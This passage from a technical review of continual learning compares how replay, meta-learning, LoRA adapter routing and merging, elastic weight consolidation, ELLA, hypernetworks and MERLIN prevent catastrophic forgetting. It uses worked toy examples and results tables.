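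Kuo and colleagues' method shows the difference within a single algorithm. For each task, it learns a vector of step sizes, one for each network parameter, and freezes the vector when the next task begins. Like u₁ in MOML, this vector is as large as the model and no longer changes, but unlike u₁, it affects every later update. The system multiplies it by the gradient of that task's stored examples, so the vector has no effect without them. The method forgot less than plain replay when all ten tasks shared a buffer of 1,000, 250 or 100 images, though its accuracy fell as the buffer shrank.

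A meta-learner with stored examples is much better off because it can take the inner step on some of an old task's examples and compute the outer gradient on others, just as if the task were still present. In the one-parameter example, stored data from task 1 would bring w back from 1 to 0 if the system drew the two tasks equally often.

A meta-learner needs examples for both the inner step and the outer loss. If it has only one example per class, it must use that example for both, which risks overfitting. The outer loss then measures how well the model fits data it has just trained on, which is a poor guide to how well it will adapt to new data from that task.

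### Meta-learners that store every example

Several meta-learners store examples, so the kind of memory a method uses does not determine which field it belongs to. A method may also store examples without being designed mainly to prevent forgetting. *Online Meta-Learning* (Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced follow-the-meta-leader, which extends MAML to tasks that arrive one after another. The method keeps all the data from every task. At each update it picks one of the tasks seen so far at random, draws two separate samples from that task's data, and uses one for the inner step and the other for the outer gradient.

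Their aim was to learn each new task faster. In their words, they "sidestep the problem of catastrophic forgetting" by keeping everything. Their measure of success is regret,

Σ f_t(U_t(w_t)) − min_w Σ f_t(U_t(w)),

where f_t is the loss on the task in round t, w_t is the meta-model at that time, and U_t adapts a model to the task. The second sum belongs to the best single meta-model chosen with hindsight. For a class of well-behaved convex losses, they proved that regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of tasks. But regret scores each task only in its own round. A system could forget a task completely after that round without any increase in regret, unless the loss also made it worse at later tasks.

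In the experiments, follow-the-meta-leader learned new tasks from less and less data. On a sequence of 90 tasks, each to find the position and orientation of an object in an image, it solved many of the later ones with only ten examples. But its storage and computing time grow with the number of tasks. Yap and colleagues object that retraining on old data defeats the purpose of online learning, and *Fully Online Meta-Learning Without Task Boundaries* (2022) also argues that the method is not fully online.

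A learner that stores every old task can still forget if it samples too few of them during training. Yap and colleagues tested a modified version of follow-the-meta-leader and got mixed results across the datasets. They note that drawing many more old tasks from the buffer could have given perfect memory, but they drew few to keep the method online.

### Meta-learning to make a small buffer go further

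Retention is one of the main aims of meta-experience replay (MER), which adds Reptile steps to replay and needs only a small buffer. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, fill the buffer by reservoir sampling. MER combines each new example with random stored examples in several batches, and trains on each batch one example at a time. It can move the parameters part of the way back toward their earlier values after every small batch, whereas the version for language models does so only every 500 steps.

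The table shows final average accuracy on 20 tasks with 1,000 training examples each. The smallest buffer can hold one image per digit per task.

| Examples in the buffer | GEM, Permuted MNIST | MER, Permuted MNIST | GEM, rotated digits | MER, rotated digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 83.0% | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| 500 | 69.3% | 77.5% | 74.9% | 82.1% |
| 200 | 55.4% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 77.4% |

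Training without any memory scored 55.4% on Permuted MNIST, so GEM's smallest buffer did not improve final accuracy there. Only part of MER's advantage over GEM comes from meta-learning. Riemer and colleagues found that plain replay also did better than GEM, but that the two were about equal when they used the same kind of buffer. Adding meta-learning to replay improved accuracy further, and it seemed to help more when the buffer was small.

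They also checked whether the Reptile steps made the gradients agree more, as intended. On Permuted MNIST, the average dot product between the gradient on a new example and the gradients on random past examples was −0.57 with plain replay and +0.04 with MER. So on average, learning a new example interfered with old ones under plain replay and helped them slightly under MER.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* ran Reptile alone to test whether the meta-learning step could prevent forgetting without stored examples. With a model of about one billion parameters, forgetting got much worse as the sequence grew from three languages to five, as it did in ordinary sequential training. When half of each batch was old text and the Reptile step was kept, average forgetting was negative, meaning that the loss on earlier languages ended, on average,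 below its previous best. This is good evidence that MER depends on its stored examples. Aligning the gradients of recent batches does little for a language that none of those batches contain.

### Stored examples in both steps

Wang, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Meta Lifelong-Learning with Limited Memory*, a different group from the one behind MOML, use stored examples in a way much closer to MAML. Their method, Meta-MbPA, extends MbPA++, the language system that takes extra gradient steps on stored examples at test time. MbPA++ trains the model to do well before those steps, although it makes its predictions after them. Meta-MbPA removes the mismatch by taking an inner step on stored examples N_x during training too:

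θ_x = θ − α∇L(θ; N_x).

The outer loss is the loss of θ_x on the training example x. When x is a replayed example, both the inner and the outer step use data from the memory. An absent task can therefore change the shared parameters, which cannot happen with MOML's memory.

Meta-MbPA stored about 5,750 of the 575,000 text-classification training examples (1%), choosing ones unlike those already in the memory. Its accuracy averaged 77.3% over four task orders, compared with 37.8% for sequential training without protection against forgetting and 78.9% for joint training on all the data. Accuracy fell to 73.1% without the meta-learning objective, at the same memory size, and to 75.9% without the extra steps at test time. Training on the stored examples alone gave only 50.4%, so most of what the model learned came from the full stream, and the small memory helped to preserve it.

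At test time, Meta-MbPA takes 30 gradient steps on random samples from the whole memory, once for the entire test set, whereas MbPA++ adapts separately to each input. This amounts to a short final round of replay, so it is less like MAML than it first appears. It needs no task label, and it reduced the time for the text-classification test from 66.6 hours to 2.9.

Stored examples can also lower accuracy at test time if they represent the old tasks badly. When Wang, Mehta and colleagues filled the memory with examples the model was unsure about, many inputs had no good match from their own task, and the nearest stored examples often came from other tasks. Leaving out the test-time steps then raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.8% for Meta-MbPA and from 41.2% to 65.4% for MbPA++.

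## Stored parameters that protect old tasks: frozen copies, anchors and shared bases

MOML's stored models did not protect absent tasks because neither the updates nor the predictions used them. Other methods do use their stored parameters. Some freeze a copy of the old model and run it when its task appears. Elastic weight consolidation uses the old parameters as an anchor, keeping the current weights close to them. ELLA (2013) builds every task's model from shared parts and uses the stored models to limit how those parts can change.

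### Frozen copies, from whole networks to small adapters

Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, give each new task its own column of layers and freeze the columns of earlier tasks. The new column's layers also take input from the frozen columns, so a new task can reuse old features. The frozen columns take no input from the new one, so their outputs don't change. Each task adds a whole network to storage, plus connections from every earlier column. The system needs a task label at test time to select which column to read.

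Today the copies are usually much smaller. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA,

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Only A and B are trainable, so an adapter has r(m + n) parameters for a matrix with mn entries. If m = n = 1,024 and r = 8, that is 16,384 parameters instead of about a million. For T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-LoRA*, put the size of an ordinary rank-8 adapter at 2.36 million parameters per task, or 0.3% of the model.

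In the two-weight model, suppose the frozen base weights are (0, 0). Task A's adapter adds (1, 1), which gives the correct output of 2 for the input (1, 1). Task B's adapter adds nothing, because the base already gives the correct output of 0 for the input (1, 0). With a task label, the system picks the right adapter and makes no error on either task. If it picks task A's adapter for task B's input, the output is 1 instead of 0, although no stored weight has changed.

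### Choosing the right adapter without a label

A router is a component that can replace the task label by predicting which task an input belongs to. In *The Geometry Is the Memory*, Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026) measured how much depends on this prediction, using a frozen image model with one rank-8 adapter trained per task. Their router stores the average of the frozen model's features for each class's training images, and a single matrix that describes how features vary around these averages. It compares a new image with the stored averages, ranks the tasks, and blends the adapters of the top three.

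The table's label columns show results when the system is told the task and uses only that task's adapter. ImageNet-R is a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

| Benchmark | Correct task ranked first | Accuracy, router | Accuracy, label | Forgetting, router | Forgetting, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 88.0% | 88.6% | 96.9% | 5.2 points | 1.3 points |
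| CUB-200 (birds), 10 tasks | 89.7% | 87.0% | 89.8% | 4.7 points | 3.5 points |
| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 69.7% | 73.3% | 86.2% | 8.6 points | 2.5 points |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, most of the forgetting disappears when the system is given the task label. Some of that improvement comes from using one adapter at full strength instead of a blend, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of choosing the right adapter. A little forgetting remains even with the label, probably because all tasks share one final classifier, which has more classes to choose from after every task. The system sometimes classifies an image correctly even with the wrong adapter. When it used only the top-ranked adapter on CIFAR-100, it classified 88.4% of images correctly, slightly more than the share it routed to the right adapter.

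Language tasks can be much easier to tell apart. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (Tong, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used eight tasks as different as completing Python code and summarizing meetings, with one adapter per task on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

Tong and colleagues' router sent every test input to the right adapter, and forgetting was zero in both task orders they tried. The average score was 55.7, compared with 59.4 for joint training on all eight tasks.

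A router can itself forget, because it learns the tasks one after another too. When Tong and colleagues trained a small network as the router with ordinary gradient descent, its accuracy fell by an average of 21.7 points with each new task. Their successful router uses ridge regression instead, which fits a linear model by minimizing squared error plus a penalty on large weights. If h is the feature vector of an input and y encodes its task, the best router weights are

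(Σ hᵀh + λI)⁻¹ Σ hᵀy.

The old inputs appear only inside the two sums, so the system can store the sums, add each new task's contribution, and get the same router it would get by training on all the data at once. This works because squared error is a quadratic function of the weights, and a few stored numbers fully determine a quadratic function.

Another option is to train a gate for each adapter that controls how strongly the adapter acts on an input, as in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025). On the same eight tasks, gates reduced forgetting from 8.1 points to 1.0. But the method has to restrict the directions in which the gates can change to keep new gates from disturbing old ones, which amounts to adding a second continual-learning method to the first.

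Perfect routing on eight very different tasks is weak evidence that routing will work on longer sequences. In *Beyond Routing Saturation*, Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that common benchmarks for models that handle images and text have only 4 to 10 tasks, and that fixed phrases in the prompts often reveal the task. They built a sequence of 34 tasks with similar prompts. A simple system with one adapter per task gave the most weight to the right adapter for 83.8% of inputs. Its average score was 54.6, compared with 60.0 when it was given the correct task label. The best replacement router they tried raised these figures to 87.7% and 56.1.

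The effect of choosing the wrong adapter depended on the tasks. Yi and colleagues tested six common confusions by forcing the system to use the wrong adapter each time. Scores averaged 12.5 points lower than with the usual blend, but for two similar question-answering tasks the wrong adapter scored 2.1 points higher.

Measured routing accuracy also depends on the test inputs. *Macaron-V1* (2026) reports that a deployed router chose correctly among four labels for 99.1% of 6,448 samples, but these samples came from the adapters' training data. Tong and colleagues' system lost 1.3 points on six tests of general ability, even though the original model's weights were frozen and the router was supposed to send general questions to that model. Misrouted questions are the most likely cause.

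Storage grows by one adapter per task. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues reduced each adapter to 147,000 parameters on T5-Large by training only a small square matrix for each adapted layer, which limits changes to directions taken from the pretrained weights. The router adds a fixed amount of storage, which can be larger than that of the adapters. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, their router uses a matrix with 16.8 million entries, while each adapter has 66,000 parameters.

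### Merging the adapters

Merging the adapters into one set of weights avoids both routing and growing storage. In the two-weight model, adding both adapters to the base gives (1, 1), so task B's output is 1 instead of 0. Adding half of each gives (0.5, 0.5), which halves the error on task B but reduces task A's output from 2 to 1. Merging removes the guarantee that made frozen copies attractive, because every adapter now affects every input.

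Rahimi Azghan and colleagues tested this with their own adapters on 15 language tasks. When the system summed the adapters, forgetting was 12.9 points in one task order and 8.8 in another. With a router, it was 0.01 in both. The stored parameters were frozen either way, so freezing alone was not enough to preserve the old tasks.

Scaling adapters down before merging can help. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) treats the original language model's abilities as the first task and measures how far they decline as adapters are merged in. Naive merging lowered scores by 10.5 points on school mathematics and 18.3 points on programming. Scaling the updates by one half kept scores within measurement error of the unmerged model's. These scores cover only the original model's abilities, and halving an adapter may also weaken the skill it was trained for. The same study found that some adapters on public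 sites fail basic checks of their origin, and that one defective adapter in a merge can look like catastrophic forgetting.

*Merge before Forget* (2025) merges each new adapter into a single shared one as soon as its task is learned, so storage stays constant. For visual question answering, *Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models via Aligned Model Merging* (2025) found that merging caused less forgetting than training one adapter on all the tasks in turn, and that its results depended less on task order.

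Merging can outperform routing when the router is poor. On ImageNet-R, Heidari and colleagues' router ranked the right task first for only 70% of images. A system that summed all its frozen adapters reached 75.2% accuracy on the same benchmark, about two points more than the routed system. The summed system also had the advantage of stored image features from old tasks, which it used to rebalance its classifier.

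### Anchors: elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps a single network and lets all its weights change, but makes it costly to change the ones that mattered for old tasks. At the end of task A, the system saves the weights θ* and an importance value F_i for each weight. It then trains on task B by minimizing

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

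where L_B is the loss on task B and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is an approximation to task A's loss. At θ*, training on task A has finished, so the gradient of its loss L_A is close to zero. The first term in a Taylor expansion that matters is then the second-order one:

L_A(θ) ≈ L_A(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at θ*. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so EWC keeps only an estimate of the diagonal. F_i is the Fisher information, the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to weight i. A large F_i means that a small change in that weight would change the outputs a lot.

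In the two-weight model, task A ends at (1, 1) with the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and both importance values are 2. Task B's loss is w₁², so EWC minimizes

w₁² + λ(w₁ − 1)² + λ(w₂ − 1)².

The minimum is at w₁ = λ/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 1. The last row of the table replaces the diagonal with the full Hessian.

| Penalty | Final weights | Output on task A (target 2) | Output on task B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
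| None | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| EWC, λ = 9 | (0.9, 1) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Full Hessian, any λ above 0 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

No value of λ lets EWC solve both tasks. Task A only needs the two weights to add up to 2, so a drop in w₁ does no harm if w₂ rises by the same amount. This relationship appears in the Hessian's off-diagonal entries, which EWC discards. EWC therefore penalizes any change in w₂, even one that would offset the change in w₁. It works best when the tasks depend on different weights, because then the importance values correctly show which weights can change without harming the old task.

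With the full Hessian, the penalty in this example equals task A's loss exactly, because that loss is quadratic. Most losses are not quadratic, and for them even the full Hessian is reliable only near θ*. Suppose a classifier has one weight w and gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 5 the probability is 99.3%, the loss is almost flat, and the importance value is only 0.0066. If training on a new task moves w to −5, the old loss rises by 5 and the probability of the correct class falls to 0.7%, but the penalty with λ = 1 is only 0.33. EWC can therefore give the least protection to the network's most confident predictions. A larger λ would compensate here, but it would also restrict weights whose importance was estimated correctly.

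EWC's results on language models are rather poor. When Tong and colleagues trained a model on eight tasks in sequence, old tasks lost an average of 9.5 points with EWC and 11.5 without protection in one task order, and 12.0 and 12.3 in the other. On 15 varied tasks with T5-Large, Rahimi Azghan and colleagues measured forgetting of 27.1 points with EWC and 48.4 with plain sequential training of one adapter. Both groups were proposing rival methods and may have tuned EWC less carefully than their own. It is also unclear from these results how much of the forgetting came from errors in the approximation and how much from a badly chosen λ.

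EWC needs no task label at test time if the tasks share an output layer. But it needs task boundaries during training, because it saves the weights at the end of each task. In class-incremental learning, it also lacks the direct comparison between old and new classes that replay provides.

Keeping a separate penalty for each old task requires storing two numbers per weight per task. But these penalties sum to a single penalty of the same form, so two numbers per weight are enough for any number of tasks. For example, if a weight had the value 1 with importance 2 after one task, and the value 3 with importance 6 after another, a single penalty with importance 8 around the value 2.5 has the same effect. EWC stores no training examples, although the MOML paper cites it as a memory that does. It uses the old data once, to calculate the importance values, and can then discard the data.

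### A shared basis: ELLA

Ruvolo and Eaton (2013), in *ELLA*, keep the full Hessian, which is possible because their models are small. ELLA stands for Efficient Lifelong Learning Algorithm. It assumes that related tasks have models made from the same few components:

θ_t = L s_t.

Here θ_t is the list of d parameters for task t, and L is a matrix whose k columns are the shared components, or basis. The vector s_t contains k coefficients that specify how much task t uses each component. A penalty keeps most of these coefficients at zero, so each task uses only a few components.

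If all the data were available, the system could choose L and the coefficients to minimize the average loss over all tasks. But every change to L would then require going through all the old examples again. ELLA avoids this by summarizing each task's data. Let f_t(θ) be the average loss on task t's examples, α_t the parameters that minimize it, and D_t half the Hessian at α_t. The gradient at α_t is zero, so the second-order expansion is

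f_t(θ) ≈ f_t(α_t) + (θ − α_t)ᵀ D_t (θ − α_t).

The first term is a constant and does not affect the minimum. Replacing θ with L s_t gives the objective

(1/T) Σ [ (α_t − L s_t)ᵀ D_t (α_t − L s_t) + μ‖s_t‖₁ ] + λ‖L‖²,

where T is the number of tasks so far, ‖s_t‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared entries of L. The examples no longer appear. For linear models with squared error, the expansion is exact and nothing is lost. (One equation in the paper has an extra factor of 1/n_t, where n_t is the number of examples. It appears to be a misprint, since D_t already contains this factor and the later equations omit it.)

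When a new task arrives, ELLA takes three steps.

1. Fit α_t and D_t using the new task's data alone.
2. Hold L fixed and find the coefficients s_t that best reproduce α_t, giving more weight to errors in the directions where D_t is large.
3. Hold all the coefficients fixed and find the L that minimizes the objective over every task so far.

The third step needs only two running sums. Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero gives

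(1/T) Σ D_t L s_t s_tᵀ + λL = (1/T) Σ D_t α_t s_tᵀ.

This is a set of linear equations in the entries of L. Each task adds a fixed amount to the coefficients and another to the right-hand side. ELLA stores both totals, adds the new task's amounts to them, and solves for L, just as Tong and colleagues' router adds each new task to its stored sums.

### How the stored models protect an old task in ELLA

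A basis with one column is enough to show the effect. Without the penalties, if task 1 has the fitted parameters α₁ = (1, 0), then L is (1, 0) and s₁ is 1 after task 1. Suppose task 2 has α₂ = (1, 1) and D₂ is the identity matrix. The best coefficient is s₂ = 1, which leaves a loss of 1 on task 2 because the second parameter is 0 instead of 1.

ELLA now updates L. The first entry stays at 1, since both tasks agree on it. The second entry becomes some number b, and ELLA chooses b to minimize

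c b² + (1 − b)²,

where c is the stored curvature of task 1's loss in the second parameter. The solution is b = 1/(1 + c).

| Curvature c for task 1 | New basis L | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | (1, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Task 1's examples are gone, but its term c b² is still in the objective. The term keeps b small if the second parameter matters to task 1, and otherwise leaves task 2 free to set b. MOML also fits a model for every task, but once a task is absent, its term drops out of the outer gradient. ELLA is therefore the clearest case of stored per-task models that serve both transfer and retention. A new task starts from components that earlier tasks shaped, and their stored α_t and D_t limit how far the components can move.

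Old tasks can also improve, which is impossible with a frozen copy. Low curvature means that the task's own data gave little evidence about a parameter. If later tasks that share the component provide better evidence, the update also improves the old task's model. Ruvolo and Eaton call this reverse transfer.

### What Ruvolo and Eaton found

They tested ELLA on one synthetic problem and three real ones: detecting land mines from radar images of different regions, recognizing facial movements in different people, and predicting exam scores at different London schools. Each region, school, or combination of person and movement was a task. They compared ELLA with a batch method that trains on all tasks together, and with separate models that share nothing. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the batch method's.

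| Problem | Tasks | ELLA | Separate models | ELLA's speedup over batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mines | 29 | 99.7% | 98.0% | 1,350 times |
| Facial movements | 21 | 99.4% | 97.3% | 1,828 times |
| Synthetic regression | 100 | 97.7% | 92.9% | 5,026 times |
| London schools | 139 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 2,721 times |

ELLA performed nearly as well as batch training in a tiny fraction of the training time. Sharing between tasks helped only modestly. On the real problems, ELLA was only about two points better than separate models, which were also faster to train, and on facial movements the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison was somewhat unfair to ELLA, though, because Ruvolo and Eaton chose its settings from the training data but chose the other methods' settings to maximize their test scores.

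Ruvolo and Eaton compared each task's accuracy just after ELLA learned it with its accuracy after the last task. ELLA changes s_t only if task t returns, so any change in accuracy must come from L. Later learning rarely made the early models worse, and the earliest tasks tended to gain the most.

They also proved that the change in L from one task to the next shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so later tasks disturb old models less. The proof assumes that tasks are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so the guarantee would not apply if the tasks changed in character over time. Each task only has to appear once, whereas MOML's guarantee holds only if every task keeps returning.

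### Labels, storage and extensions

ELLA needs a task label at test time to select the right coefficients. Its largest running sum has (dk)² entries regardless of the number of tasks, and each new task adds only its k coefficients. For the school data, with d = 27 parameters per model and k ≤ 10 components, that is at most 72,900 entries plus ten coefficients per school.

This count assumes that each task arrives in a single batch. If a task returns with more data, ELLA subtracts the task's old contribution from the sums and fits the task again. This requires keeping α_t and D_t separately, and the published algorithm also uses the task's old examples in the new fit. Ruvolo and Eaton suggest a learner that updates its fit as data arrive, which could avoid storing the examples.

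A description of a task can partly replace its training data. *Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning for Improved Performance* (Isele, Rostami and Eaton, 2017) gives the example of a controller that balances a pole, where the description is the pole's mass and length. The method learns a second basis for the descriptions and uses the same coefficients s_t with both bases. It can then work out the coefficients from a new description alone and use them to predict a model for a task without any training data.

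The basis can also spread knowledge between systems that cannot share their data. In *Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition* (Rostami, Kim and colleagues, 2018), each of several learners keeps its own basis and exchanges it with its neighbors, without sending examples or task-specific models.

ELLA fixes the number of components in advance, whereas the algorithm in *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations* (Cao, Liu and Vempala, 2021) adds features only when a new task needs them. It first tries to solve the task with a combination of existing features. If the error is low enough, it stores only that combination's coefficients, and otherwise it learns new features. For linear features, the paper proves that if k true features underlie all the tasks, a version that periodically compresses its features needs at most 2k of them, no matter how many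 tasks arrive. The compression uses no old examples.

Sharing features also reduces the number of examples needed in this setting. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning m tasks separately to an error of ε takes dm/ε examples, and learning them with shared features takes (dk^1.5 + km)/ε. With d = 1,000 input dimensions, m = 1,000 tasks and k = 10 true features, that is about 42,000/ε examples instead of 1,000,000/ε.

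ELLA's exact method does not scale to large networks. One of Rahimi Azghan and colleagues' compact adapters for T5-Large has only 147,000 parameters, but its full Hessian would have more than 21 billion entries, about 28 times the number of parameters in T5-Large itself.

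## Replaying model parameters instead of examples

A system that keeps a separate network or adapter for every task needs more storage with each new task. Parameter replay replaces this collection with a single generator network that produces the weights for each task when they are needed. The generator also learns the tasks one after another, so it can forget how to produce the weights for earlier ones. To prevent this, the system regenerates the old tasks' weights and trains the generator to keep producing them while it learns the new task, which requires no examples from the old tasks.

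### Hypernetworks

*Continual learning with hypernetworks* (von Oswald, Henning and colleagues, 2019) uses a hypernetwork as the generator. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, called the target network. Its input is a task embedding e_t, a short list of numbers that identifies task t. The target network's weights for task t are h(e_t; φ), where φ are the hypernetwork's parameters. The loss is still the target network's loss on the task's examples, but gradient descent adjusts φ and e_t, because the target weights exist only as the hypernetwork's output. When the task ends, the system saves e_t and stops changing it.

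Before task T begins, the system also saves a copy φ* of the hypernetwork's parameters. It then minimizes

L_T(φ, e_T) + (β/(T − 1)) Σ ‖h(e_t; φ*) − h(e_t; φ)‖², with t running from 1 to T − 1,

where L_T is the loss on the new task and β sets the strength of the penalty. For each old task, the saved copy regenerates the old weights, and the penalty rises if the current hypernetwork produces different ones. (The published version computes the current output one tentative update ahead, which helped slightly.)

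The penalty is motivated by an ideal system that stores every old input and trains the network to keep producing the same outputs for them. This could require thousands of input-output pairs per task. A hypernetwork needs only one pair per task because its only input for a task is that task's embedding.

The two-weight model shows how the penalty works. Suppose the hypernetwork consists of two pairs of numbers, p and q, and turns the embedding (a, b) into the target weights ap + bq. Task A has the fixed embedding (1, 0), and training on it gives p = (1, 1) and q = (0, 0). Task B has the fixed embedding (1, 1), so its target weights are p + q.

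| Training on task B | p | q | Weights and output for task A (target 2) | Weights and output for task B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1), output 1.5 | (0, 1), output 0 |
| Penalty, any β above 0 | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1), output 2 | (0, 1), output 0 |

Without the penalty, gradient descent lowers the first entries of p and q equally, which worsens performance on task A because its weights also depend on p. With the penalty, only q changes. EWC could not solve both tasks at any penalty strength because its penalty opposed the increase in w₂ needed to offset the decrease in w₁. The hypernetwork avoids this conflict by giving each task its own weights, but it needs a task label at test time to select the embedding.

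This small hypernetwork is equivalent to ELLA's shared basis, with p and q as the components and the embedding as the coefficients. The penalty also resembles ELLA's, but ELLA penalizes errors more in directions where the old task's loss is steep, while von Oswald and colleagues treat all weights equally. For example, their penalty is the same whether task A's weights drift from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9), which leaves the output at 2, or to (1.1, 1.1), which raises it to 2.2. Holding old weights in place also leaves later tasks little room to improve them, whereas ELLA allows such improvement.

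### Producing the weights in chunks

A network's last layer needs a set of connections for every number it outputs, so a hypernetwork that produced a large network all at once would be much larger than that network. Von Oswald and colleagues' hypernetwork instead produces the weights in chunks. It runs once per chunk, using the same task embedding each time and a second embedding that identifies the chunk. The system then joins the results. For ResNet-32, an image network with 468,540 weights, the hypernetwork produced 7,000 weights at a time and had 457,336 parameters, including the embeddings of six tasks. The saved copy φ* roughly doubles the storage during training.

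This hypernetwork learned CIFAR-10 and then five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100 with virtually no forgetting, and it did better than networks trained from scratch on each task. On a sequence of 100 Permuted MNIST tasks, accuracy on the old tasks barely fell unless β was too small, but setting β too large lowered accuracy on each new task.

These results assume a task label. On the five pairs of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.8% with the label. Without one, the system can generate a network for every task and use the one that makes the most confident prediction for the image. Accuracy was then 87.0% when all tasks had the same two possible answers, and 69.5% when the system had to choose among all ten digits. Both are far better than an unprotected network, which scored 60.1% and 19.9% in van de Ven and colleagues' tests. The system can still pick the wrong network, because a network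 can make confident predictions about images from a task it never learned.

Self-generated examples can fill this gap. Von Oswald and colleagues used a hypernetwork with parameter replay to protect a generator of digit images from forgetting. To protect an ordinary classifier as well, they trained it on the generator's images mixed with images from each new task. Accuracy rose to 98.0% when the tasks shared the same two answers.

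### MERLIN step by step

MERLIN, which Joseph and Balasubramanian introduced in *Meta-Consolidation for Continual Learning* (2020), learns a distribution of weights for each task instead of a single set. It was designed for data that the system can go through only once.

1. Train ten small classifiers on random subsets of the task's data.
2. Cut their weights into chunks of 300 and fit a variational autoencoder (VAE) to the chunks. The VAE's encoder compresses each chunk to a point z, here just two numbers, and its decoder turns z back into weights. Along with the VAE, learn a prior for the task, which is a normal distribution over z, and store its mean and variances.
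3. For every task so far, draw z from the stored prior, decode it into the weights of a classifier, and train the VAE on these generated classifiers. The priors stay fixed.
4. At test time, draw 30 classifiers from the decoder, fine-tune each on a few stored examples, and let them vote.

If ψ stands for the weights of a classifier for task t, the VAE's training maximizes

E[log p(ψ | z, t)] − KL(q(z | ψ, t) ‖ p(z | t)).

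The first term rewards the decoder for reconstructing the weights from z. The second keeps the encoder's distribution q close to the task's prior, so that a z later drawn from the prior will decode into usable weights.

The third step, replay, has a weakness. In the printed algorithm, the decoder trains on the new task's classifiers before it generates the old ones, so replay can only preserve what survived that training. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this by regenerating the old weights from a copy of the generating network saved before it trains on the new task.

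If the system has no task label, the fourth step changes, and MERLIN draws z from the average of all the tasks' priors. There is no obvious reason why a point midway between several tasks should decode into a classifier that is good at any of them, so the fine-tuning probably matters a lot here.

### MERLIN's results

MERLIN had the highest average accuracy on all five benchmarks in the 2020 comparison. On Split CIFAR-100, it reached 43.5%, compared with 40.6% for GEM, which uses stored examples to constrain updates. The table also includes iCaRL, another method that stores examples, and a version of MERLIN that samples one classifier instead of 30.

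| Benchmark | GEM | iCaRL | MERLIN, 30 classifiers | MERLIN, one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 86.7% | 89.9% | 90.7% | 86.6% |
| Permuted MNIST | 82.5% | not applicable | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 34.1% | 38.8% | 40.1% | 30.1% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 72.6% | 82.9% | not tested |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 40.6% | 27.1% | 43.5% | not tested |

Voting among classifiers explains much of MERLIN's lead. With one classifier, MERLIN did no better than GEM on any of the three benchmarks where Joseph and Balasubramanian tested that setup. On Split CIFAR-100, MERLIN led even though it forgot more than GEM (2.9 points versus 1.3). The comparison also leaves out plain replay, which had already matched or beaten GEM on most benchmarks in other studies.

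MERLIN combines the two kinds of memory. It keeps 200 examples for the MNIST benchmarks and 400 for the others, and uses them for the fine-tuning. On Split CIFAR-100, the 400 images take up about 1.2 megabytes, roughly nine times as much as the VAE's 33,810 parameters. Two tests on Split CIFAR-10 help show what each part contributes.

In the first test, Joseph and Balasubramanian did not train the VAE, so the classifiers came from an untrained decoder and learned only from the stored examples. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 53.5%, so the stored examples alone are clearly not enough to train a classifier. The lower score is probably close to guessing, because the classifiers apparently had to choose only between the two classes of each task. A network without protection scored 73.2% on the same benchmark, which it could hardly have done if it had to choose among all ten classes. Joseph and Balasubramanian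 nevertheless describe these results as needing no task label.

It is less clear that the VAE preserved the old tasks, because a classifier that had just finished the last task would also be a much better starting point for fine-tuning than the output of an untrained decoder. The right comparison would have been to fine-tune an ordinary sequentially trained network on the same 400 images, but the paper does not report this.

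The second test varied the number of stored examples. Increasing it from 100 to 2,000 raised MERLIN's accuracy from 77.9% to 88.4%, but GEM's only from 77.4% to 80.5%. MERLIN therefore makes better use of a large buffer, but with 100 examples the two methods are practically equal. No test removed the stored examples, so we don't know how well the generated classifiers would do without them.

### The generative adversarial meta-model

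*Recall-Oriented Continual Learning with Generative Adversarial Meta-Model* (Kang and Choi, 2024) uses no stored examples or fine-tuning. Its generator, GAMM, also learns from many versions of each task's network, but the versions for a given task all come from one training run. That run produces a Bayesian neural network, which has a normal distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Each distribution's mean and variance come from the values that the weight took during the last passes through the data. The system can then sample as many networks as it needs from these distributions.

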